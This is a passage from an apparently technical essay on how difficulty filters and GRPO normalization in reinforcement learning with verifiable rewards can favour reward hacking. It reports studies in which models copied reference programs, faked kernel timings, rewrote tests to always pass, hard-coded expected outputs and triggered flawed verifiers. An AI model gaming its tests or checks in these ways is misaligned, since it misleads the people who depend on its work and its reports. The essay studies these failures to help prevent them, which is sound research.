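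*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined internal features of models trained on single problems of different difficulty. Two features linked to wordy filler became stronger after training on hard problems, by 0.83 and 0.44 on the study's scale, and weaker after training on easy or medium ones, by 0.47 to 0.59. Filler isn't a way to fool a verifier, but both studies are consistent with the idea that easier tasks can limit a habit that hard ones encourage.

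### How much a rare success counts

The relative payoff weights every task in the pool equally, but GRPO doesn't, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) called this a question-level difficulty bias and removed the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO.

A lone success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about 3.9, against 1 for each success in an evenly split group. A hack therefore gains most when few other attempts in its group pass, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. But the lone success's advantage is only 48% of the combined advantage of the eight successes in the evenly split group. Without dividing by the standard deviation, it would be 23%, so the division roughly doubles the lone success's relative influence.

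The two-strategy model gives the average effect over many groups. On one task, GRPO's expected push on the tendency t is

weight × q(1 − q) × (s − h)

where the weight is the average standard deviation of the task's groups, divided by p(1 − p). For large groups, this is about 1/√(p(1 − p)), the difficulty weight that Bay and Yearick derive for GRPO in general. With groups of 16, the weights for the four kinds of task in the first pool are 3.4 (mastered), 1.9 (h = 0.5), 2.8 (h = 0.1) and 3.7 (unsolvable). GRPO thus emphasizes both ends of the range, where failed shortcuts lose most and successful ones gain most. With these weights, honest work leads by 0.32 in the first pool instead of 0.31, and the shortcut leads by 0.14 in the second instead of 0.10. The weight never changes which strategy wins on a single task, but it can change the total.

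Dr. GRPO weights all tasks equally, apart from a constant. Dynamic sampling keeps GRPO's weights, because the groups it discards would have had no effect and the replacements come from the same pool. On average, it makes the updates larger but keeps the same balance between shortcuts and honest work. A window changes that balance because it removes groups that would have contributed to the updates.

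Bay and Yearick calculate that, on the Big-Math problems, the division raises the share of the learning signal that comes from very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of difficulty labels, measured a smaller effect in actual training with groups of eight. When a group contributed at all, GRPO scaled up the rewards by a factor only about 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones. (Easy prompts also produce lopsided groups, so the gap between the hardest prompts and an evenly split group is larger.) The main difference between the hardest and easy prompts was how often they contributed, which averaged 2.1 steps per run for the hardest and 5.3 for the easy ones.

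In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, with 16 attempts at each task. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing its own. The researchers think that when the model couldn't write a correct kernel, copies were probably the only attempts to earn a reward, and that normalization then reinforced these rare successes disproportionately. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which also took shortcuts on some tasks, and tightened the checks. They didn't run the small model without normalization, so we don't know how much normalization contributed. In the two-strategy model, a task with h = 0 favours the shortcut with or without normalization.

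There is some evidence that the direction of the push at the start of a run predicts whether hacking will persist. Li and colleagues trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on arithmetic and programming tasks, starting when about a quarter of attempts were hacks. A more reliable checker caught some of the hacks and lowered their reward, using a method that varied between runs. They used the average push on hacks at the start to predict whether hacking would nearly disappear or persist. The direction of the push predicted the outcome correctly in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered a prediction in advance. The size of the push didn't reliably rank the methods. The test also covers only hacks that pass the ordinary check, which can't have a negative advantage unless the better checker catches some of them. Comparing the average reward of shortcuts and honest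 attempts would require counting failed shortcuts too.

### When the odds vary with difficulty

The illustration assumed that the shortcut works equally often on every task. This is plausible for a trick that replaces the tests, which can work however hard the problem is, but less so for a rule of thumb that happens to give the right output on simple problems. If the shortcut worked only 5% of the time on the tasks with h = 0.1, honest work would earn 0.05 more than the shortcut in the window of 0.02 to 0.2, instead of 0.20 less. If hard tasks had weaker tests, the shortcut would work more often on them, and the illustration would understate its advantage there.

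The model may also take shortcuts more often on hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found this in most combinations of model and game, although the same planted shortcuts were available at every level of difficulty. Each task then has its own q, and the factor q(1 − q) gives more weight to tasks on which the model takes the shortcut in some attempts but not others. Suppose that in the first pool the model takes the shortcut in 1% of its attempts at mastered tasks, 20% of its attempts at unsolvable tasks and 5% of the rest. Training on the unfiltered pool would now strengthen the shared part of the tendency. Honest work still earns much more than the shortcut on mastered tasks, but the model takes the shortcut there too rarely for the penalty to have much effect.

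### Substitute and add-on shortcuts

So far, a shortcut has meant another way to earn the reward for solving a task, such as guessing the answer. A substitute shortcut like this gains the model nothing on tasks it already solves.

In the programming tasks in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a program earns 0.5 points if it compiles and another 3 if it passes the real tests, a weaker check that the model can exploit, or both. Deng and colleagues suggest that hacks compete with fewer correct programs on hard problems. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which uses similar tasks, gives the same explanation for why models learned to hack in 60% of runs on easy problems and all runs on hard ones.

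A model can also attempt a real solution and add the shortcut as a backup in case the solution fails. If the shortcut rescues 30% of failed solutions, the gain on each task is 0.3 × (1 − h). This is never negative, so the shortcut no longer lowers reward on mastered tasks, and any filter that lowers the average h increases the average gain. In the first pool, the gain is 0.12 without a filter, 0.15 with the window of 0.2 to 0.8, and 0.27 with the window of 0.02 to 0.2.

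An add-on shortcut earns reward on top of the reward for solving the task. This is possible when the score has no natural ceiling, as with rewards for speed. In *Kevin*, a correct kernel earns 0.3 plus the ratio of the reference program's running time to its own, so a kernel that only matches the reference earns 1.3. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model in a similar project learned to manipulate the timing, which made its code appear 18 times faster without any real improvement. Under the reward in *Kevin*, that trick would raise the score from 1.3 to 18.3. More recently, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for fast kernels, flagged 14.5% of the submissions from AI agents as exploits.

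Difficulty affects the two kinds of shortcut in opposite ways. A timing trick earns reward only if the program is also correct, so it earns the most on tasks the model has mastered and nothing on tasks it can't solve. Removing tasks with a high rate of correct programs would take away most of that reward. A filter based on the spread of scores could instead select mastered tasks because of the trick. If all 16 programs are correct and equally fast, the group has no effect on training. If one of them uses the timing trick, the scores differ, so the filter would select the task and that program would get an advantage of 3.87.

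### Curriculum-induced covariate shift

Researchers who train agents in games have studied the broader problem of how selecting tasks affects what an agent learns. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*. A curriculum is any rule that chooses tasks as training proceeds, and covariate shift is a mismatch between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets afterwards.

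They give the example of a self-driving car that learns to drive on roads with occasional black ice, which it can't see in advance. A curriculum may select icy roads more often because they are harder. The car then learns to drive as if ice were common, which is right for the selected roads but makes it too slow on the original ones in good weather.

The shift causes this problem only when the agent's observations don't reveal the hidden condition. The agent then has to judge how likely each condition is from what it has observed and how often each came up in training, and the curriculum has changed those frequencies. If the observations already reveal the condition, its frequency in training doesn't affect the best action. This reasoning assumes that every condition in the original set still appears in training at least occasionally.

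Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where the agent passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct, and the agent can't tell which. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns 3 points, while the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns 10. Always choosing the banana therefore averages 3.0 points, against 2.1 for the apple, but the apple becomes the better choice if it is correct more than 77% of the time. A curriculum based on regret kept changing how often each fruit was correct, and its agent did worse than one trained on random levels. The best agent's curriculum controlled only the rooms and didn't change how often each fruit was correct.

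This simple correction, naive grounding, prevents the trainer from selecting rare conditions for extra practice. Their main method, Sample-Matched PLR or SAMPLR, allows that practice but corrects what the agent learns from it:

1. The curriculum selects a level, such as an unusually icy road, and the agent observes it and chooses an action.
2. A second simulator takes the car's current position and speed but redraws the ice it hasn't yet encountered, using the original frequency of ice and what the agent has experienced so far.
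3. The second simulator applies the action and calculates the result and the reward.
4. The optimizer learns from this fictitious result instead of the real one.

The agent thus often trains on icy roads, but the reward for each action reflects how common ice really is. Jiang and colleagues prove that at equilibrium the agent behaves almost as well as possible on every level in the original set, including rare ones, when its choices are judged by the original frequencies. Training on random levels guarantees this only on average.

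They tested the method on Formula 1 tracks with invisible ice. About 6% of the track was icy under the original distribution, and they also tried much icier tracks:

| Average score | Random levels | Uncorrected curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original frequency of ice | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 40% ice | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% ice | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

The uncorrected curriculum did worst, for a different reason than in the self-driving example. It selected too little ice because ice-free tracks allow higher scores and therefore more regret. As with the two pools of tasks, you can't predict which way a selection rule will skew training just by knowing the rule.

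This problem can appear even when training seems to go well. *DRED* (2024), which studied adaptive selection of levels in the Procgen games, proposes measuring it as the agent's average score on the levels as the trainer selects them, minus its average score when all training levels count equally. The study found that in three of the 16 games, adaptive selection brought no improvement on new levels and lowered scores on the training levels. In one of the three, Miner, the agent still did well on the levels selected for it, so the lower scores came from the shift in levels and not from a failure to learn.

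The same reasoning applies to shortcuts if the hidden condition is whether an honest attempt would succeed. If the model can't tell mastered tasks from unsolvable ones before it decides how to work, training on the first pool with a window of 0.02 to 0.2 would make it favour the shortcut on every task, although honest work earns 0.31 more on the pool as a whole. If it could recognize each kind of task and learn a separate habit for each, it would take the shortcut only on the 300 tasks where the shortcut earns more, and changing how often those tasks appeared wouldn't change its choice on any of them.

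The trainer can correct the skew if the filter only makes some tasks rarer. With weights like those of Xu and Ding, the trainer could enlarge the updates from under-sampled tasks and shrink those from over-sampled ones. This would restore the original balance on average, but it would give up some of the filter's emphasis. The correction doesn't work for a window with fixed limits, because the window removes mastered tasks completely and leaves no failed shortcuts on them to weight more heavily.

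## Why guessable and faulty tasks pass a difficulty filter

Comparing the two pools required knowing h and s for every task, but a trainer sees only the pass rate. A pass rate of 50% may mean that the model solves the problem half the time or that it is guessing between two answers.

### Questions the model can guess

If a model knows nothing about a true/false question and picks at random, the verifier accepts half of its attempts. The question's learnability is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible score. Formats with more possible answers score lower:

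| Answer format | Chance of a lucky guess | Learnability | Chance that 16 attempts include a success and a failure | Chance of passing a window of 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.5 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.19 | 99% | 60% |
| Number from 000 to 999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.6% | almost zero |

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) explains that GRPO strengthens whatever is more common in accepted attempts than in rejected attempts at the same prompt. When a model guesses blindly between true and false, only the answer reliably separates the two groups, so the model may memorize it. Training also rewards or penalizes the reasoning before each guess, but at random. These random updates should roughly cancel out over many questions, though each is as large as a GRPO update can be, because half the group passes. Training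 does consistently reinforce the habit of guessing, because a guess earns 0.5 on average and "I don't know" earns nothing.

Most questions fall between full knowledge and none. Suppose that the model works out the answer to a four-option question with probability h and otherwise guesses. The verifier accepts h + (1 − h)/4 of its attempts, and the lucky share of those is (1 − h)/(1 + 3h):

| h | Pass rate | Lucky share of accepted attempts | Learnability | Learnability if the model couldn't guess |
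|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 3% | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 20% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 69% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.27 | 92% | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Guessing makes a question that the model can work out only 2% of the time look almost as useful as one it can work out half the time. Guessing alone gives a pass rate of 0.25 on a four-option question, so a filter with a lower limit of 0.2 would never exclude one as too hard if it measured pass rates exactly. The effect is worse with true/false questions. Their pass rate is 50% only when h is zero, so a filter centred on 50% favours the questions the model knows nothing about.

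Real guesses aren't uniform. A model that can rule out two options does better than 25%, and one that favors a well-written wrong option does worse. The calculation also treats guessing as a backup, so it never lowers the model's score. If the model guessed instead of reasoning, it would earn more only where h was below 0.25.

### The life of an exploitable task

On some tasks, no honest attempt can pass (h = 0), perhaps because the answer key is wrong. If nothing else passes either, the pass rate is zero and the filter drops the task. But if the verifier has a flaw that always works (s = 1), the pass rate equals q, the share of attempts that use the flaw.

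| q | How the task looks | Chance that 16 attempts include a success and a failure | Chance of passing a window of 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Hopeless | 1.6% | almost zero |
| 1% | Very hard | 15% | almost zero |
| 10% | Hard | 81% | 7% |
| 50% | Ideal | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 90% | Nearly mastered | 81% | 7% |
| 99% | Mastered | 15% | almost zero |

The task's learnability, p(1 − p), is now q(1 − q). In the two-strategy model, a task strengthens the tendency to take the shortcut at a speed of q(1 − q) × (s − h), and here s − h is 1. A trainer that ranks tasks by learnability therefore gives this task its highest rank just when the task teaches the shortcut fastest. The trainer drops the task only after the model has learned to use the flaw almost every time. In the training logs, the task would look like a hard problem that the model gradually mastered.

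Dynamic sampling accepts the task as soon as one attempt in a group finds the flaw, whereas a pass-rate window of 0.2 to 0.8 almost always excludes the task while q is 1%. The window therefore gives some protection against rare exploits, but that protection ends if training on other tasks makes the shortcut more common.

If the flaw is slightly unreliable, the task can stay in training even after the model learns to use the flaw every time. When s is 0.95, such a model still fails at least once in 56% of groups of 16, and dynamic sampling keeps those groups. They contain no honest attempts to compare with, so the updates favour whichever versions of the shortcut work best.

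Filtering does remove many faulty tasks. If 100 tasks have wrong answer keys and the model can exploit the verifier on ten of them, a filter discards the other 90. But those 90 would have contributed nothing to training under GRPO, and only the shortcut earns reward on the ten that remain.

### Right answers by wrong routes

In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) trained three models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on mathematics, using GRPO with dynamic sampling, and tracked which hard problems the models learned. A problem counted as hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. A hard problem counted as unlearnable if the verifier accepted at least one attempt during training but the final model still solved it in less than 10% of 32 attempts. They trained each model three times and classified a problem as learnable or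 unlearnable only if all three runs agreed.

| Share of hard problems | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 31.6% | 14.2% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 21.9% | 16.7% |
| No accepted attempt in at least one run | 23.5% | 37.7% | 47.2% |

A shortage of successes didn't explain why some problems were unlearnable. Reusing old successes so that every group of eight contained exactly one didn't close the gap with learnable problems, and neither did a separate test with groups of 64. GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning behind correct answers. It gave lower grades on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the difference in grades grew during training.

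In one example, the model had to find the volume of a three-dimensional region in which no coordinate is negative. It described the region as a flat square with some negative coordinates and calculated an area of 256. It then multiplied by one eighth for no valid reason and got 32, which is the correct answer.

A fluke like this isn't a method the model can repeat, so rewarding it doesn't make the next attempt more likely to pass. On this evidence, many such problems waste training more than they lead the model to cheat. However, this classification can't identify a shortcut that the model did learn, because the shortcut would raise the pass rate and the problem would count as learnable. The reasoning on learnable problems improved substantially early in training, which suggests that shortcuts weren't the main cause of progress on them. Chen and colleagues also note that in longer runs the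 reward on some unlearnable problems rose sharply while performance on separate validation problems fell. Either a newly learned shortcut or memorized answers could produce that pattern.

Flawed reasoning is common among accepted attempts in general. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a language model to check correct attempts by three models, and it found at least one invalid step in 20% to 40% of them. These flawed attempts were most common on problems the models rarely solved. The calculation for guessing predicts the same pattern, although invalid steps also include ordinary mistakes.

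Ding and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its correct attempts used flawed reasoning throughout training. That share should have fallen if low ability were the only cause, and they think the reward sustains the flawed reasoning. In a trial that counted these flawed successes as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher score on the AIME competition. They conclude that flawed successes help a model early on and hold it back later.

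GRPO offers some protection against faulty shortcuts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* compares it with RFT, a method that imitates successful attempts. Models trained with RFT accumulated many more invalid ways of combining steps than those trained with GRPO. GRPO also learns from failures, so a trick that often fails becomes less likely even if it sometimes appears in a successful attempt. This protection is weakest for tricks that rarely fail.

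Larger models also use doubtful methods. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The problems came from science competitions and HLE, a benchmark of very difficult questions. A panel of language models judged whether each solution replaced the essential step with guessing, a search, or a formula recalled without derivation. The panel judged 44.1% of GPT-4.1's correct answers to be shortcuts, the largest share of any model, and 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, the smallest. Among all solutions, right or wrong, the share was 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE, compared with 2.2% on a separate set of easy textbook problems.

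Difficulty wasn't the only influence on the share, which was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. Ren and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas.

Other prompts discouraged shortcuts and let the model decline to answer. In the strictest case, the share of shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Counting only properly derived answers, accuracy fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts that a verifier checking only final answers would have rewarded.

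The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions in a set of 300 that experts had labeled. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, but with those error rates the panel would overcount shortcuts wherever their true share was below about 30%.

One of their examples is also debatable. A model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root of the product, tested nearby numbers for primality, and multiplied candidates until the result matched. They classify this as a shortcut because it bypasses the intended number theory, but a matching product proves the answer is correct, since a whole number has only one factorization into primes.

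### Faulty tasks in carefully checked benchmarks

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted for the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be conservative. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 of the 350 and removing 12.

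FrontierMath is for testing, but *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* uses it to illustrate what can go wrong in training, since its problems are probably better made than most training tasks. The essay argues that a model trained on the faulty problems could earn reward only by thwarting the grader. But the model could also earn reward by making the same mistake as the problem's author. The pass rate is then above zero, the filter may keep the problem, and training reinforces the mistake without cheating. If the model neither makes that mistake nor finds an exploit, the filter drops the problem.

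Software tasks can have faults of a different kind. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real bug repairs that experts had already screened. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

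- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the code that the description didn't specify. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so many valid repairs failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

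This audit comes close to a direct test of how filtering changes the proportion of faulty tasks, because OpenAI chose the tasks by pass rate. If the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, the 82 faulty tasks made up 16% of the whole benchmark, and setting aside the consistently solved tasks raised that share to 59%. Those 362 probably have fewer faults of this kind, since a model is unlikely to succeed consistently when the tests reject valid repairs. But the 138 audited tasks include any that o3 never solved, which a filter would normally also drop, so the proportion of faulty tasks among those dynamic sampling would keep could be higher or lower than 59%.

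A nearly impossible task can still have a pass rate above zero. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter, and the sentence "Hidden tests will check new behavior." A model trained on such a task would earn reward for predicting the tests instead of following the description.

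OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, as before. Others have tests that cover too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete repair can pass. Strict tests can make an easy task look moderately hard, and weak tests can do the same for a task the model can't fully solve, so a difficulty filter may select either task because of its fault.

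### Game levels that can't be learned

Choosing training tasks by regret can cause a similar problem for agents in games. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a T-shaped maze with a goal at one of its two ends. The agent can't see which end is correct. It gets 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one, so no strategy can average more than zero across the two possible goal positions. Regret is the gap between the agent's reward and that of a player who knows where the goal is, who always gets 1. The agent's average regret therefore can't fall below 1, however long it trains. In ordinary mazes the reward is at most 0.9, so regret can't exceed 0.9. A trainer that always picks the mazes with the highest regret ends up using only T-mazes, although the agent could still improve on the others. Beukman and colleagues call this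 regret stagnation.

They demonstrated it with a guessing game. An agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers, and only some levels show which one that is. On levels that hide the answer, rewards and penalties are ten times as large. A correct pull there earns 10, while guessing averages −9.7, so a guessing agent has a regret of 19.7. On levels that show the answer, regret can't exceed 2. The trainer chose levels with hidden answers almost exclusively, and its agent never learned to use the answer when it was shown.

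Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the high-regret levels. It then starts a new buffer that admits only levels the agent can tell apart from the earlier ones, without changing the agent's behaviour on those earlier levels. An agent trained this way solved every visible level. However, Beukman and colleagues designed these games to produce the problem and gave the trainer exact regret values. They note that stagnation has rarely mattered in earlier benchmarks, partly because the usual substitutes for regret are inaccurate.

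Scoring by learnability solves only part of the problem. A hidden lever has a success rate of 1/64 and a learnability of 0.015, so visible levels would score higher once the agent began to solve them. A T-maze has a success rate of one half and keeps the maximum score of 0.25 forever, because the agent can't tell its two versions apart. A true/false question that a language model can only guess also scores 0.25, but the model can recognize the question and memorize its answer, after which the filter drops it.

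### Remedies and their gaps

The most direct remedy for guessing is to remove guessable questions before training. A trainer can have a model guess the answer several times without reasoning, and discard the question if any guess is right. With eight random guesses, this removes 99.6% of true/false questions, 90% of four-option questions, and less than 1% of questions with a three-digit answer. It also removes questions that the model can answer correctly from memory, but that is a small loss. A larger problem is that the filter misses many shortcuts because they take more work than a quick guess. For example, it wouldn't detect that a model can find the answer by numerical search, or that the verifier accepts any response containing the right number.

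Pang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *FEVO*, rewrote such questions instead of discarding them. Much of the training material for their financial model consisted of multiple-choice exam questions. They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn these into open questions, sometimes producing several from one original by building each around a different answer option. They acknowledge that a rewritten question may have no valid answer, so they kept only those judged clear, complete, solvable and easy to verify, which left about 32,000. The same training run also discarded questions the model always or never answered correctly, but exploitable tasks can pass that kind of filter, so it may not have removed faulty questions that the checks had missed. The main comparison is with a model trained only by reinforcement learning, so it measures the effect of the earlier training stages and doesn't isolate the effect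 of rewriting. Some open questions may also still be guessable because they have only a few plausible answers.

Another way to reduce the reward for guessing is to ask for more than a label. Ding and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a solution contained an error, which is a yes/no question. When the model correctly reported an error, they subtracted up to one point depending on how far its reported location was from the real one. A lucky guess then scores between 0 and 1 instead of always 1. That is still better than the −1 for a wrong label, so the penalty reduces the reward for guessing but doesn't remove it.

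Flaws in the verifier need a different check. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of awkward inputs. The procedure generates wrong responses of known types, such as an answer that contradicts itself or a program that prints the expected result without calculating it. It runs each response through the verifier and a stricter version, and records where the two disagree. The developer fixes the verifier for those cases and tests it again with new ones.

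Ray tried this on three verifiers with deliberate bugs:

| Verifier | Wrong responses accepted | After all fixes | A fix with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 83% | 0% | Requiring a clearly marked final answer: 83% to 23% |
| Requests to external tools | 87% | 0% | Checking the values in the request: 75% to 37% |
| Short programs | 56% | 0% | Ignoring printed text: 55% to 26% |

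A search over a fixed set of responses, with only the reward as feedback, found an exploit in the mathematics verifier within two tries in 94 of 100 trials. Ray planted the bugs behind the high acceptance rates, so those rates don't indicate how common such flaws are in practice. When tested, the existing checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong responses. All ten contained the right value but didn't present it as the final answer in the required form.

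The zeros apply only to the responses that Ray generated, and a model may find a different wrong response that the verifier accepts. Stricter checking can also reject correct responses. An alternative to math-verify accepted none of the 60 wrong responses, but it could read only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. Fuzzing also does not address faulty tasks or lucky guesses. Even a perfectly reliable verifier will accept a wrong answer if it matches a faulty answer key, and it should accept a correct guess.

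A judge that reads the reasoning could catch some of those guesses. The main method in *FAPO* gives a sound correct answer 1 point, a flawed correct answer 0 and a wrong answer −1. But GRPO's normalization can undo this penalty. If a group contains one flawed success and fifteen wrong answers, the flawed success still gets an advantage of 3.87, the same as without the penalty, because normalization removes the difference in scale. The penalty has an effect only if the group also contains a sound solution, which never happens on a task that honest work can't solve. Giving flawed successes −1, as Ding and colleagues did in their earlier trial, would remove the reward in this case too. But it would also make the judge's mistakes do more harm, and many of the models they tested as judges objected to trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

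Reviewing the tasks addresses faults that none of these methods can fix. This used to take a lot of expert time, but AI agents can now do much of the work. In the audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a pipeline of agents with a final human check judged 200 tasks broken, while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken. They disagreed most about tests that cover too little, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the pipeline in only 4.1%. Such tests let incomplete work pass, so the pipeline was weakest at finding the faults that a model in training could exploit most.

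## How a shortcut rewarded on one task spreads to others

A weak test directly rewards shortcuts on only one task, but training changes parameters that the model uses on every task. There are two accounts of what happens next, both supported by good experiments. In the first, the starting model already took shortcuts, and training leaves their ratio to honest solutions about the same. In the second, training amplifies shortcuts until they crowd out honest solutions.

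### Inherited mistakes

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested the first account experimentally. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, fixing it before seeing the data. The experiment trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short programming tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One copy was rewarded for passing the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a newer set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

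The weak tests raised the reward during training by 8.4 percentage points but made almost no difference to the model's ability. On 292 unseen tasks, scored with the newer tests, the copy trained on weak tests did 0.2 points worse, and the upper confidence limit for the gap was 0.75 points. Programs that passed the weak tests but failed the newer ones made up 14.5% of accepted programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no increase in this share, although one of these experiments would probably have missed a four-point rise.

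The wrong programs could have spread through training, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive and only wrong programs received a positive advantage. Dynamic sampling wouldn't have filtered out many of these tasks, since it keeps any group with both accepted and rejected attempts. On tasks where the weak tests accepted only false positives before training, 77% of groups had both.

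The starting models explain much of the result. Zhang sampled programs from them before reinforcement learning and kept those that passed the weak tests but failed the newer tests. On 9 of 11 recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives.

However, these were mostly mistakes rather than hacks. A detailed review of the main model's 2,821 false positives confirmed that 48% were wrong, while many of the others had failed because of faults in the newer tests. For the most common recurring error, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for known hacking tricks found none. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models don't necessarily learn to exploit weak tests, but weaker evidence about a trick that would work on many tasks.

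### Amplified shortcuts

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) let models use a trick of that kind. The model must combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It writes two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The reward depends only on whether the test passes, but the researchers can check every solution against the original puzzle.

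Two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the other six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to contain hacks, before applying reinforcement learning again. These models hardly cheated at first, but one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the hacks from the solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning, its cheating stayed near zero. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after training on the hacks. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same puzzles, with hacks in 10% of the demonstrations, and also found that models quickly learned to exploit the test under ordinary reinforcement learning.

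The behavior spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues measured what share of the solutions that passed the visible tests had hard-coded the expected results. That share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for a related coding model. These increases combine the effects of the demonstrations and of reinforcement learning. For a third model, Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after the demonstrations to 17% after reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning accounts for that rise. The models had also switched from rewriting the test to copying its answers, which suggests that they had learned something broader than one exploit. A language model classified the solutions, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

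In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) show that a verifier's error rate predicts such effects poorly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using verifiers with different planted errors. The model got 21% of the sums right before training.

| Verifier's error | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% |
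| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Random errors did little harm because the model couldn't learn to trigger them. The model could still write a proper calculation after "Certainly", so it kept some of its skill. To trigger the last verifier, the model learned to write Python-style code and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

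The starting model mattered here too. A different model that never wrote "python" during training learned almost normally with the same faulty verifier. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the original model didn't exploit the flaw. Exploiting it would still have earned more reward at first than doing the arithmetic, so the model probably improved at arithmetic before the habit could spread.

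Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. Their conclusion leaves open when training will strengthen a shortcut the model already has.

### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this question using a tiny transformer (the kind of network behind language models) with about 100,000 parameters. The tasks are the 64 products of two numbers from 2 to 9, and the model must answer with two digits. Because there are only 100 possible answers, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each one at every training step instead of estimating it from samples.

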